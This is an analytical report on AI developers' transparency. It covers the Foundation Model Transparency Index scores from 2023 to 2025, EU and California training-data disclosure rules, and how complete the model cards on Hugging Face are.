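Eight of the 13 companies list the safety measures they take in post-training, and five of those eight specify which risk each measure addresses. Wan and colleagues credit Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI with evaluating whether the measures work, although IBM's report contains no such evaluation. IBM explains that its model can't follow instructions before post-training, so the usual tests are unsuitable at that stage and there is no earlier result to compare with. The scorers accepted this explanation and awarded the point. So at most two companies published evidence that these measures reduce risk.

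### What users may do and what they actually do

Developers disclose far more about permitted uses than about how people actually use their models. All 13 companies state who may use their model and for what purposes, which earns two of the five points for the acceptable use policy. The other three points are for disclosing how the company enforces the policy, how often it enforces it, and whether its rules differ by region. Companies earned just under half of those points, and only Anthropic earned all three.

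No company gives detailed statistics on how much people use its flagship model. Writer earned all five points for usage data and IBM earned four, but a company can earn a point by admitting that it lacks information, and both say they lack important information about how their business customers use the models. Anthropic probably offers the most substantial information, including findings from a million consumer conversations and an analysis of the economic tasks people carry out with Claude.

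The lack of usage data also limits what readers can learn from other disclosures. Some companies publish the environmental impact of an average query, but readers can't calculate the total impact without the number of queries.

Companies also rarely disclose facts about their models' impact, such as user numbers, the largest business customers and the largest government contracts. Alibaba, Amazon, DeepSeek and xAI earned none of the seven points for impact. Alibaba, Amazon, Google, Meta and xAI do not explain in their privacy policies whether users who ask for their data to be deleted can also have it removed from the training data.

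### The reasons companies give

Some companies acknowledge that they are withholding information. Amazon acknowledges this for 33 indicators, Google for 30 and Anthropic for 27, in each case about half of the points the company missed. Anthropic repeatedly explains that the information is proprietary and that keeping it private protects the company's competitive advantages and intellectual property. Google gives more specific reasons, which outsiders can assess separately.

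Google says it withholds training compute because competitors could learn about its approach by combining a FLOP figure with the number of parameters and a summary of the training data, and because bad actors could use this information to find security vulnerabilities. The concern about competitors has some basis. Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, so a rival who knows two of the three quantities can calculate the third. (For a mixture-of-experts model, only the parameters that process each token count.) But Google does not disclose parameters or tokens either, and a FLOP figure alone would reveal only their product, so the argument is a better reason to withhold some of these numbers than to withhold all of them.

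Google also argues that total compute is an increasingly poor guide to a model's capabilities or risks, because models are becoming more efficient. This may well be true, and it is a reason for readers to rely less on the figure, but it does not show that publishing the figure would do harm.

Google says it withholds information about its training data mainly for security, because attackers who know a developer's sources could plant material there to corrupt the model, a technique called data poisoning. This is a plausible reason not to publish a detailed list of websites, but a much less plausible one for withholding the total size of the data or the mix of languages, and Google gives no reason on those two indicators. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from disclosing their data, but Google doesn't cite lawsuits as a reason.

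Google states that it is not yet technically feasible to measure energy use precisely and consistently, and that the industry has no standard method, especially for comparing companies. Figures from different methods could indeed produce a misleading ranking, but the Index awards the same point however much energy a company used, and it accepts rough estimates such as IBM's. Google itself published a method in August 2025 for estimating the environmental impact of running its models, though not of training them.

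Google withholds the cost of its Gemini model, which it treats as highly confidential business information that could expose its research investments and product plans. Outsiders have little basis for judging how much harm disclosure would do. A company can publish such figures, as IBM has, but most of IBM's describe a model with only 8 billion parameters. Competitors presumably have less to gain from those than from the same figures for Gemini.

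Eight of the 13 companies, including Google and Anthropic, describe how they protect their models' weights from theft. Wan and colleagues think companies can give the level of detail this indicator requires with little or no loss of security. Google and Anthropic evidently agree, although both cite security as a reason for withholding other information.

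## Did transparency rise in 2024 and fall in 2025?

Companies averaged 37 out of 100 in the first edition of the Index in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and 40.69 in December 2025. The rise was largely real, although most of it came from companies answering the Index team's request for information. About two-thirds of the fall came from a change in which companies were scored. The rest came from harder questions, fewer reports written by companies, and information that some companies stopped publishing.

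### The first two editions

In 2023 the team scored ten developers, from Meta at 54 points to Amazon at 12. According to Bommasani and colleagues, developers earned 17% of the available points on compute, 17% on data labour (the people who write and label training data) and 11% on impact. *The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that no developer disclosed much about its model's effects, such as how many users it had or how they could seek redress for harm.

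The 2024 edition kept the same 100 indicators and scoring standard. The top score was 85, including all 32 upstream points. It went to StarCoder, a code-writing model that Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow built with the research collaboration BigCode. The start-up Adept scored lowest, with 33 points, including one upstream point. The average score for compute rose from 17% to 51%, and for policies on model behaviour from 23% to 69%. The average fell only for outside access to training data, from 20% to 7%. Impact stayed very low at 15%, and no developer earned a point for disclosing the market sectors or individuals its model affected, or where its users were.

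### Why scores rose in 2024

The change in which companies were scored explains little of the rise in 2024. The eight developers that Bommasani and colleagues count in both editions gained 19 points on average, close to the headline rise of 21. One of the eight, Hugging Face, is a doubtful match because it built the model scored in 2023 with a different partner, BigScience. Most of the gain came from three developers: AI21 Labs (50 points), Hugging Face and its partners (32) and Amazon (29). The other five rose by about 8 points each.

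The switch from the team's own searches to company reports, which could include unpublished information, mattered far more. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that companies disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators on average, or 233 pieces of information in all, which raised the average score by 14.2 points. Without this information the average would have been just under 44, so it accounts for about two-thirds of the rise.

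The remaining 7 points or so may reflect new disclosures between the two editions, a change of flagship model at five of the eight returning developers, or documents that the 2023 searches probably missed. The new method could also lower a score. In 2023 the team several times found a disclosure that met an indicator even though the company didn't think so. In 2024 it accepted the company's view in such cases and gave a 0.

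The scores of AI21 Labs, Meta and OpenAI allow the most direct comparison, because the team assessed the same models against the same indicators in both editions. AI21 Labs rose by 50 points, Meta by 6 and OpenAI by 1. AI21 Labs published its first model card, for Jurassic-2, during the 2024 process, and new information made up roughly half of its score. OpenAI changed only one disclosure, explaining that it had released a tool to detect AI-generated text and had taken it down because it was inaccurate.

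Some of the new information was substantial. Writer disclosed that it had trained its model on 1,024 Nvidia A100 chips for 74 days, using 8.2 × 10²³ FLOP and 812 MWh of energy. (It also reported 910,000 chip-hours, but 1,024 chips running for 74 days would total 1.8 million. The larger figure is more plausible, since the smaller one would require the chips to average about 80% of their peak speed.) Aleph Alpha, a German developer, disclosed that all its data workers were its own employees, working in Germany under German labour law.

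Other scores rose because developers said they had nothing to disclose. The average for data labour rose from 17% to 50%, in large part because Microsoft, Mistral and StarCoder's developers stated that they used no data workers from outside their own organisations. The other 11 developers averaged 36%. These statements are useful, but they don't show how companies that do hire outside data workers treat them.

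Transparency therefore rose in 2024, in the sense that companies made a good deal of information public for the first time. But they released most of it because the team asked for it, so the rise is weak evidence that they had become more forthcoming in general.

### Different companies in 2025

The team scored nine companies in both 2024 and 2025, and six of them in all three editions:

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change from 2024 to 2025 |
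|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | −9 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | −14 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 | −37 |
| Average of all nine | – | 55.3 | 49.2 | −6.1 |
| Average of the six scored in every edition | 35.8 | 53.8 | 43.0 | −10.8 |

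AI21 Labs' 2024 score is 75, which is its 2023 score of 25 plus the 50-point rise that Bommasani and colleagues report. Meta's score has fallen 23 points since 2023, though one passage in Wan and colleagues describes this as its latest fall.

The overall average fell by 17.2 points before rounding, while the nine companies scored in both years fell by 6.1 points on average. The other 11.1 points come from the change in which companies were scored. The five developers that dropped out after 2024 had averaged 62.6, and losing them lowered the overall average by 2.6 points. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5, which lowered it by another 8.5. The newcomers had no earlier scores, so these figures cannot show whether they had become more or less transparent since 2024.

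The two averages also cover different groups of companies. In 2024 the team scored only developers that agreed to write a report. Five developers it contacted, including xAI, did not take part and were left out of the average. In 2025 xAI again did not take part, but its score of 14 was included. The closest 2025 equivalent to the 2024 average of 58 is therefore the average for the seven companies that wrote their own reports, which is 54.

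The nine companies' average fall of 6 points also combines large gains and losses. IBM and Writer gained 47 points between them, while the other seven lost a total of 102, and the average for those seven fell from 54 to 39. Stanford HAI is right that some companies' scores dropped sharply.

### Who wrote the report

In 2025, the six companies whose reports Wan and colleagues wrote averaged 25 points, while the companies that wrote their own averaged 54. The team gives two reasons for the gap. A company can include unpublished information in its own report, and companies that decline to write one may be more secretive anyway.

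Their evidence for the first reason is strongest in the upstream domain, where companies rarely publish details such as how their staff are organised. On 59% of upstream indicators, only companies that had written their own reports earned the point, compared with 17% of model indicators and 22% of downstream indicators. However, IBM earned every upstream point, including some that no other company earned, so the 59% partly reflects one unusually thorough company.

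To test the second reason, Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators that depend on inherently public information, such as open weights or terms of use, which the team could find without a company's help. Companies that wrote their own reports earned an average of 4.6 of these six points, and the others earned 3.5. Every company earned the two points for its terms of use and its change log, so the difference comes entirely from the other four indicators, on which the averages were 2.6 and 1.5. Companies that declined to write reports therefore also disclosed a good deal less on indicators where it should not matter who wrote the report, although four indicators are limited evidence.

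Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025, and their experience was very different. Anthropic lost 5 points and still finished above Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta, all of which had written reports. Mistral lost 37. Anthropic's staff worked extensively with the team after seeing its draft, which may have made up for much of the difference. (DeepSeek responded to its draft as well.)

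For the seven companies that wrote their own reports in both years, the average fell from 56.0 to 54.1. With the companies and the report writers held constant, the fall is about 2 points rather than 17. This probably understates the decline, because it excludes Mistral, whose fall may well have been partly genuine.

The number of company reports fell from fourteen in 2024 to seven in 2025, which is itself a loss of transparency. No new company volunteered, and of the earlier participants, Microsoft declined and Stability AI did not reply.

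### Harder questions

Of the 100 indicators in 2025, 9 are unchanged, 55 are new, and the team made the other 36 by rewriting, splitting or merging old ones. The change was deliberate, as Bommasani and colleagues had already suggested stricter criteria for indicators that most developers satisfied. In the earlier editions, scorers had also usually rounded up when a disclosure seemed worth half a point.

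The change to the capabilities indicator can lower a developer's score even if it discloses the same information. The old version gave a point for "any clear, but potentially incomplete, description of multiple capabilities". The new one requires a list of the capabilities that the developer specifically trained for in post-training. Suppose that Northfield, the invented developer from earlier, publishes the same sentence in both years: "Our model can translate, summarise and write code." Northfield earns the point in 2024 but not in 2025, because the sentence doesn't say which of these abilities it specifically trained for in post-training.

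Seven of the 13 companies met the new standard. The capabilities topic also gained a stricter rule on reproducibility and an indicator on train-test overlap that no company met. The average capabilities score fell from 89% in 2024 to 40% in 2025, even though nearly every company still published results. Most of that drop surely comes from the changes to the questions.

Basic information about the model is a similar case. In 2024 developers could earn up to six points for it, and on average they earned 89% of them. In 2025 a single indicator covered all of this information, and developers had to disclose all of it to earn the point. A company that described its model's inputs and outputs but not its size would have received partial credit in 2024 and none in 2025.

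Other changes made points easier to earn, such as the limit to the five largest data sources, the credit for admitting a lack of information, and the example answers. Wan and colleagues don't estimate the combined effect of the changes, and it can't be calculated from the totals alone. The obvious way to measure it would be to score the 2025 disclosures against the 2024 indicators. Until someone does this, a fall of 2 or even 6 points could mean that companies disclosed as much as before but were asked harder questions.

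### What companies stopped disclosing

Better evidence of a decline comes from comparing what the same company disclosed on the same subject in the two years. Wan and colleagues give a number of examples:

| Company | Subject | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | Size of training data | 1.2 trillion tokens | No disclosure |
| AI21 Labs | Training compute and energy | 6.00 × 10²³ FLOP and 570 to 760 MWh | Neither figure |
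| OpenAI | Compute provider | Microsoft Azure | No disclosure |
| OpenAI | Enforcement of its usage policy | Human reviewers and automated systems, with warnings, suspensions and bans | A brief remark that the model can refuse some image requests |
| Meta | Hardware | 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips | Type of chip and total chip-hours, but not the number of chips |
| Meta | Restricted model behaviour | Three categories: crime, hateful or harmful activities, and unqualified advice | No similar disclosure |
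| Amazon | New model versions | Promise to notify customers and give them time to switch | States that it does not disclose its protocol, but labels each model's stage of life |
| Mistral | Weights | Open | Closed |

These disclosures are about different models. AI21 Labs disclosed the size of Jurassic-2's training data and did not retract that figure, but it chose not to give one for Jamba, the successor. Someone deciding whether to use Jamba therefore doesn't know how much data it was trained on.

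The losses are clearest at AI21 Labs, because the company had already shown that it could produce the figures. It reported its energy use and emissions in 2024, but in 2025 it referred readers to its cloud providers' sustainability programmes instead. It also described its hardware less precisely, though it lost no point for this. In 2024 it listed 768 Nvidia chips and 2,048 Google chips, while in 2025 it reported about 1,500 processors, split roughly 60:40 between the two makers. Its total score of 66 was still the third highest, so a high score does not guarantee that a company has kept up its earlier disclosures.

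Meta's case is more mixed. It stopped disclosing the number of chips it used, but published a total of 7.38 million chip-hours instead, which is arguably more useful for estimating how much computing the training took. Meta did not say what Llama 4 should refuse to do, which is a more serious loss. It had done so for Llama 2 in a technical report, but it published no technical report for Llama 4. It also stopped disclosing the model's training stages and objectives, and the instructions it gave to people who created data.

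OpenAI's omission of its compute provider is harder to interpret, because a developer can lose this point without trying to hide anything. In 2024 the team required developers to state explicitly who owned their hardware, even if they thought the answer was obvious. The reduced detail on enforcement matters more, because readers can't tell from the o3 system card what happens to a user who repeatedly breaks the rules.

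The main change for Mistral was the model scored, which was Mistral 7B in 2024 and Mistral Medium 3 in 2025. Mistral released the weights of only the first. A developer scored on a closed model loses a point directly and can more easily keep other details secret. Mistral lost all 15 of its upstream points and 22 points in the other two domains. No one can tell from the totals how much of this came from the model, the questions, the change in who wrote the report, or a decision by Mistral to publish less.

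The choice of flagship model could also have distorted the 2024 scores. Companies picked their own, and Bommasani and colleagues admit they could not verify that each had chosen its most significant model rather than its best documented one.

These examples show that several companies disclosed less about their newer models on particular subjects, but not how common this was. Wan and colleagues chose them as illustrations, and only a company that has already published information on a subject can later disclose less about it.

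### The gains at IBM and Writer

IBM gained 12 upstream points, 6 in the model domain and 13 downstream, despite the harder questions. This is partly because IBM learned how to answer. Wan and colleagues observe that almost every IBM disclosure follows the format of the team's examples. The team also scored an open IBM model in 2025, after scoring a closed one in 2024. But following a format can't produce a list of data suppliers or an estimate of training costs. IBM was the only company to earn the points on six indicators, so much of its gain must reflect real disclosure.

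Eleven of Writer's 16 additional points were for downstream indicators. Some of these, including points for usage data, may come from the new credit companies get for admitting they lack information. IBM's gain is more convincing than Writer's.

### Since 2023

Over the whole period, the average score of the six companies included in every edition rose 7 points, from 36 to 43. AI21 Labs and Amazon account for all of this gain. They started very low and rose by 41 and 27 points. The average of the other four fell from 44.5 to 38. Anthropic gained 10 points and Google 1, but OpenAI lost 13 and Meta 23. Meta and OpenAI went from the two highest scores of the six in 2023 to the two lowest in 2025.

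Comparing 2023 with 2025 is also difficult because the 2023 scores rest on the team's searches, while most of the 2025 scores rest on the companies' reports. That difference should favour 2025, which makes the falls at Meta and OpenAI more striking, but the 2025 questions were also harder, which would tend to lower scores. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the project's website, notes that the overall average was 4 points higher in 2025 than in 2023. Because the companies, questions and methods differed, this is very weak evidence about the industry.

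No later edition of the Index had appeared by early December 2026. Wan and colleagues expect the next one to show more disclosure about training data, because the EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of that data, and they aligned the 2025 indicators with the official template for the summary. If the team keeps those indicators and again scores companies that refuse to take part, the new scores will be far more comparable with the 2025 scores than the 2025 scores are with those from 2024.

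## Why do some developers disclose more than others?

In the 2025 Index, companies that sell only to businesses disclosed far more than the rest. This was the largest difference between groups, with or without IBM, but the reason for it is much less clear. The best evidence for any single cause of disclosure is for the law. In 2026, most of the leading developers published summaries of their training data for the first time, mainly as the EU gained the power to fine them, though the summaries are mostly vague.

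Wan and colleagues compare the average scores of several kinds of company. The last column of this table shows each difference recalculated without IBM, which scored 95 points, 23 more than any other company.

| Group | Group average | Average of the other companies | Difference | Difference without IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sells only to businesses (4) | 68.0 | 28.6 | +39.4 | +30.4 |
| Open weights (5) | 50.0 | 34.9 | +15.1 | +3.9 |
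| Signed the EU's Code of Practice (8) | 45.0 | 33.8 | +11.2 | +4.1 |
| Based in the US (9) | 43.0 | 35.5 | +7.5 | +1.0 |
| Member of the Frontier Model Forum (5) | 38.4 | 42.1 | −3.7 | +3.8 |

Without IBM, three of the differences shrink to about 4 points or less, and the one for the Frontier Model Forum reverses. IBM sells to businesses, releases its model weights, signed the Code and is American, so its score fits four different explanations.

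How a single company is classified can matter as much. Wan and colleagues report that established technology firms average 46.4 points and start-ups 35.6. Using the final scores and the groups as they list them, the averages are 41.0 for established firms and 40.4 for start-ups. The established firms average 46.4 only if xAI, which scored 14, is left out.

### Business customers

Wan and colleagues classify a company as hybrid if it offers both a phone app on Google's Play Store and its own programming interface for the model. A company with only the interface counts as selling to businesses, and one with only the app as selling to consumers. The rule is easy to check but crude, since a company that offers both counts as hybrid even if it earns nearly all its revenue from businesses.

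The business group consists of AI21 Labs, Amazon, IBM and Writer. The seven hybrid companies average 30 points, and the two consumer companies, Meta and Midjourney, average 22.5. The difference is largest in the upstream domain, where the business group earned around five times as many points as the others. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, because only three of the 715 possible groups of four among these 13 companies average 68 or more.

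Wan and colleagues' explanation is that a business takes on some of a model's risks when it builds the model into a product, so it wants to know about training data, risk tests and safeguards. A consumer choosing a chatbot can do little with such information. IBM, for example, advertises its Granite models by contrasting them with models trained on pirated data.

But if business customers were the main cause, the same companies should have led in earlier years. In 2023, Amazon and AI21 Labs had the two lowest scores among the six companies included in every edition. In 2024, the four business sellers averaged 59, while the other five companies scored in both 2024 and 2025 averaged 52. By 2025, the averages were 68 and 34. Business customers may have begun to ask for much more during those two years, but nobody has measured this.

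Large customers can also get answers under contract, without the developer publishing anything. When one company declined to take part, it told the Index team that this type of transparency wasn't appropriate for enterprise-focused companies, which is almost the opposite of the proposed explanation.

Part of the difference comes from who wrote the report. All four business sellers wrote their own, which tends to raise a score, while only three of the other nine companies did. But those three (Google, Meta and OpenAI) average 36, so a large gap remains even among companies that wrote their own reports.

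### Open weights

In all three editions, the top scorer released its flagship model's weights and the bottom scorer did not. However, open developers' advantage in 2025 comes mostly from IBM and AI21 Labs, which average 80.5, while Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, which are also open developers, average 29.7.

IBM and AI21 Labs also sell only to businesses. Among the nine companies that don't, open developers average 29.7 and closed ones 28.0, so releasing the weights makes almost no difference to the total.

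Without IBM, open developers lead by 3.9 points. Of these, 2.5 are for basic information about the model, which is hard to hide once the weights are public, and one is for the indicator on open weights itself. Releasing weights therefore seems to add little disclosure beyond what the weights would reveal anyway.

### Reputation

Five members of the Frontier Model Forum took fourth, fifth, sixth, seventh and ninth place in 2025. Wan and colleagues suggest that these large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but have no incentive to aim for a high one. Five companies drawn at random from the 13 would finish this close together only about 3% of the time. This result is suggestive but weaker than it looks, because the team tried several groupings and noticed this pattern afterwards.

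The Forum's members could resemble each other for other reasons, such as similar products and legal advice. OpenAI and Anthropic received the same result on 85 of the 100 indicators, and Anthropic earned 33 of the 35 points that OpenAI earned. Amazon and Google matched on 82. Meta matched each of the other four on fewer than 70, so membership alone doesn't produce similar disclosures. Wan and colleagues know of no evidence that the Forum coordinates what its members disclose.

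Participation is a more direct test of whether companies care about their standing in the Index. The share of contacted companies that wrote a report fell from 74% in 2024 (14 of 19) to 30% in 2025 (seven of 23). The companies that declined to write one included Adobe, Baidu, Cohere, 01.AI, Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia.

Part of this fall comes from contacting different companies. At least 11 of the 23 had written a report in 2024, and seven of those wrote one again. None of the other companies agreed to write one. But more than a third of the past participants also dropped out.

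Wan and colleagues report three reasons companies gave for declining to take part, such as a team being too busy. None involved lawsuits or trade secrets, but companies may not give their real reasons to the people who would grade them. Refusing can also protect a company's reputation. Most of the companies that declined in 2025 received no score, which is presumably less embarrassing than a low score like xAI's 14.

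### Lawsuits and competitors

Copyright lawsuits give developers a reason to conceal where their training data came from. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one such case. Lawsuits can't explain why companies also withhold their training compute, which has no obvious bearing on copyright. Competition could explain why they withhold both kinds of information.

What companies disclose about training data also fits competition somewhat better than copyright risk as an explanation. The source of the data matters most in a copyright case, while its size and mix would interest a rival. Companies earned a share of the points for disclosing how they acquired their data that was about twice their share for disclosing its properties. AI21 Labs earned 11 of the 12 points on acquisition and none of the five on properties. This is weak evidence, because a company can earn some of the acquisition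 points by stating that it did not use a certain kind of data.

Concern about liability may discourage developers from publishing risk results too. Wan and colleagues point out that good capability results help sell a model, whereas published risks could encourage lawsuits from customers the model later harms. This would help explain why far more companies earn the point for capability results than for risk results. However, the criteria for the two points differ, so fear of lawsuits may not explain the whole gap.

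Wan and colleagues conclude that disclosure varies mainly because some companies prioritise transparency more than others. They reason that pressures on the whole industry can't explain why IBM earned all 34 upstream points while Midjourney and Mistral earned none. That would follow if the pressures were equal for every company, but they aren't. A company selling an 8-billion-parameter model to banks risks less by publishing its compute than one competing to build the most capable model in the world. Companies' priorities may therefore partly reflect incentives that the Index doesn't record.

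### Signing the EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose AI models, which are roughly the same as foundation models. Companies can show that they comply by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that 13 independent experts drafted. (One of them, Rishi Bommasani, also leads the Index.)

Signatories of the Code scored 11.2 points higher than non-signatories, but signing is very unlikely to have caused the difference. The Code came out on 10 July 2025, after companies had prepared their reports, and Wan and colleagues do not believe it affected how much companies disclosed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, not the one on transparency, and counting it as a non-signatory raises the difference to 18.9 points.

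The Code may have influenced what some companies write about. Google added harmful manipulation, a risk that the Code also lists, to its safety framework. But the Code and the Act mostly require developers to inform regulators rather than the public.

### Training data summaries in the EU

The main exception is a public summary of training data. The AI Act requires developers to publish one for each general-purpose model they release in the EU, using a template from the European Commission's AI Office. The duty took effect for new models on 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce it until a year later. Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were already on the market.

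During the first few months, the leading developers largely ignored the duty to publish a summary of their training content. The advocacy group Open Future, in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), found no meaningful summaries for OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 or Mistral's third series of models. In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found only four summaries, plus a similar document from Microsoft without the official title. They searched specifically for summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI and found none.

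Later counts are much higher. Maynard's dataset of the summaries, kept on a personal website, covered 11 models from seven developers by about the middle of 2026, now including Google, Meta and OpenAI. Two of the researchers behind the January count work at the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin. The lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported 39 summaries on 7 August, five days after enforcement began. By early December, the lab's online tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries from 28 developers.

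Developers' recent behaviour is fairly strong evidence that enforcement matters. Adobe, Cohere, Microsoft and Nvidia declined to write a report for the Index in 2025, but all four have since published at least one summary. OpenAI released GPT-5 without a summary, but dated its summary for GPT-6 Astra one day before it released the model in the EU. The AI Office has also begun to use its powers. It sent developers its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

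The counts exaggerate the progress somewhat. Twelve of the 16 newest entries in the tracker are for Microsoft models, several of them quite old. The lab also lists 46 models, including 14 from Google, that it thinks need a summary but couldn't find one for. By its count, 66% of the models it knew of had a summary in August and 63% in December, so new summaries have only kept pace with the growing list of models. The list of missing summaries is preliminary and includes Palmyra X5, which was already Writer's flagship in May 2025, so Writer may have until August 2027 to publish one.

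For the 13 companies in the 2025 Index, publication has little to do with either the earlier score or the Code:

| Company | 2025 Index score | Signed the Code | Best transparency grade for a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | Yes | None found |
| Writer | 72 | Yes | None found |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | No | Not in the tracker |
| Anthropic | 46 | Yes | C+ |
| Google | 41 | Yes | C+ |
| Amazon | 39 | Yes | C+ |
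| OpenAI | 35 | Yes | C+ |
| DeepSeek | 32 | No | D+ |
| Meta | 31 | No | C |
| Alibaba | 26 | No | Not in the tracker |
| Mistral | 18 | Yes | C |
| Midjourney | 14 | No | D |
| xAI | 14 | One chapter | C+ |

Five of the seven full signatories and at least four of the other six companies have published at least one summary. The lab found none for the two companies with the highest Index scores. IBM may have published one that the lab missed, since the lab says summaries are very hard to find. In any case, IBM had already told the Index team more about its data than the template asks for.

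### How detailed the summaries are

Blankvoort and colleagues grade each summary using up to 242 questions, each worth 0, 0.5 or 1 before weighting. They give one grade for transparency, which covers clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness, and another for usefulness, which covers how easily people can find and understand the information. Of the 64 summaries with grades in early December, six received an A or A+ for transparency, nine a B or B+, 46 a C or C+, and three a D or D+. For usefulness, 27 received a D+ or worse.

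The best grades went mainly to small or public developers, such as Pleias, the Swiss AI Initiative and OpenLLM France. Some of them have less to explain. Bria AI, for example, trained its model only on licensed data, for which the template asks for little detail, and the graders leave out questions that don't apply. The grades were also checked less independently than the Index scores. For the January assessments, one person scored each summary and a second then reviewed the result with the first.

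OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, is typical of summaries from large developers. OpenAI names GPTBot, the crawler that collects web pages for training. It says it also trains on users' interactions with products such as ChatGPT and Codex, and on text from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. This is a real improvement on the 2025 Index, in which OpenAI earned one of the 17 points for data acquisition and data properties.

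Other answers are much less informative. OpenAI lists kinds of site, such as "legal and government resources", where the template calls for the most relevant domain names that the crawler visited. It names Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but doesn't specify which of its many versions it used. OpenAI ticks "Other" instead of yes or no when asked whether it has licensing agreements with rightsholders.

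These omissions are common. In August the AI Accountability Lab found that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled, so publishers can't use the summaries to find out whether a developer copied their sites. Maynard notes that Google answered only three of the six questions about kinds of source, so readers can't assume that a blank answer means no.

The template limits what even a careful developer will disclose. For text, it offers three size bands: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. The middle band covers a ten-thousandfold range, and OpenAI ticked the top one, which could mean 11 trillion tokens or 100 trillion. IBM gave the Index a figure of 12 trillion. Orr (2026) objects more broadly, in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, that such laws leave hidden the practices and reasoning companies use to build their AI systems.

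### California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a transparency report. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), the report must cover details such as supported languages, intended uses and restrictions on use. It must also include the results of any catastrophic risk assessments required by the developer's framework and disclose whether outside evaluators took part.

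The effect of SB 53 is harder to measure than that of the EU's summaries. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that a developer can comply by including the required information in its usual system card, so counting documents would reveal little. Researchers would need to compare system cards item by item from before and after the law took effect in January 2026. They would also need to allow for the Code of Practice, which covers many of the same companies.

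The 2025 Index gives some idea of where SB 53 could make a difference. The law's rules on intended uses and restrictions probably add little, because every company already disclosed these. Its rules on risk results and outside evaluators could add more, since most companies did not earn the points for those. The law does not require developers to publish training compute, energy use or usage statistics.

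SB 53 also requires developers to send the state confidential quarterly reports on catastrophic risks from their internal use of AI. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) suggests that developers draw on these reports, with sensitive parts removed, for public disclosures. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the law's purpose as generating evidence for future policy, with government bodies able to verify companies' claims. The law could achieve that purpose even if outsiders learn little more than before.

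A separate California law, AB 2013, requires high-level summaries of training data, the first due by 1 January 2026. xAI is challenging the law in court. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), a judge refused to block enforcement against xAI while the case continues, and the company asked an appeals court in November to reverse that decision. By then, xAI had published summaries for the EU.

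## How complete are the model cards on Hugging Face?

About two-thirds of the models on Hugging Face have a model card. Most cards mention training, but few describe the model's limitations or what people shouldn't use it for. The studies' results differ a good deal, mostly because the researchers chose different models. One study found no information about unsuitable uses for 99% of models, while another found some in about 60% of cards.

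### The site and its template

Hugging Face hosts more than three million models, and anyone can add one. Some are foundation models from large developers, but many more are versions that other people have adapted for a particular task or compressed to run on cheaper hardware. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced which models were derived from others and found 146 descendants of IBM's Granite 3.1. Many models on the site have no research paper, so the card may be the only documentation a deployer has.

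Hugging Face offers developers a model card template. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues, 2025) counts 39 items in the template, about a third of them optional. The items cover the model's basic details, uses, training and evaluation, and other topics such as environmental impact. The part on uses asks about out-of-scope use, meaning what people should not do with the model, and about biases, risks and limitations. Developers can also add tags that software can read, such as the licence and the names of the training datasets.

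Developers can ignore the template or publish a model with no card. But Spaces, the demonstration apps that the site also hosts, can't run without settings stored in the card. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) found that 99.5% of Spaces had a card, compared with 66.4% of models.

### How many models have a card

*The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues, 2023) found that 60.38% of 55,280 models had no card or an empty one in July 2022. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) found that 32,111 of 74,970 models (42.8%) had a card three months later. The paper also gives this share as 44.2%, which does not match its counts.

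| Date | Models | Share with a card | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | 55,280 | 39.6% | Lang Oreamuno and colleagues |
| October 2022 | 74,970 | 42.8% | Liang and colleagues |
| 2025 | 1.86 million | 67.0% | Laufer and colleagues |
| September 2026 | 3.03 million | 66.4% | Mojica-Hanke and colleagues |

The share of models with a card rose sharply after 2022 and has been flat since 2025. The rise is less impressive than it looks, because Mojica-Hanke and colleagues checked only that a README file existed, and a card can be almost empty. The shortest card that Laufer and colleagues found was 11 characters long, and half of the cards had fewer than about 240 words. They also found that models derived from other people's models tended to have shorter cards than the originals, with more template and automatically generated text. Software may therefore have written many of the additional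 cards.

The many models without a card matter less because people rarely download them. In 2022, models with cards accounted for 90.5% of all downloads.

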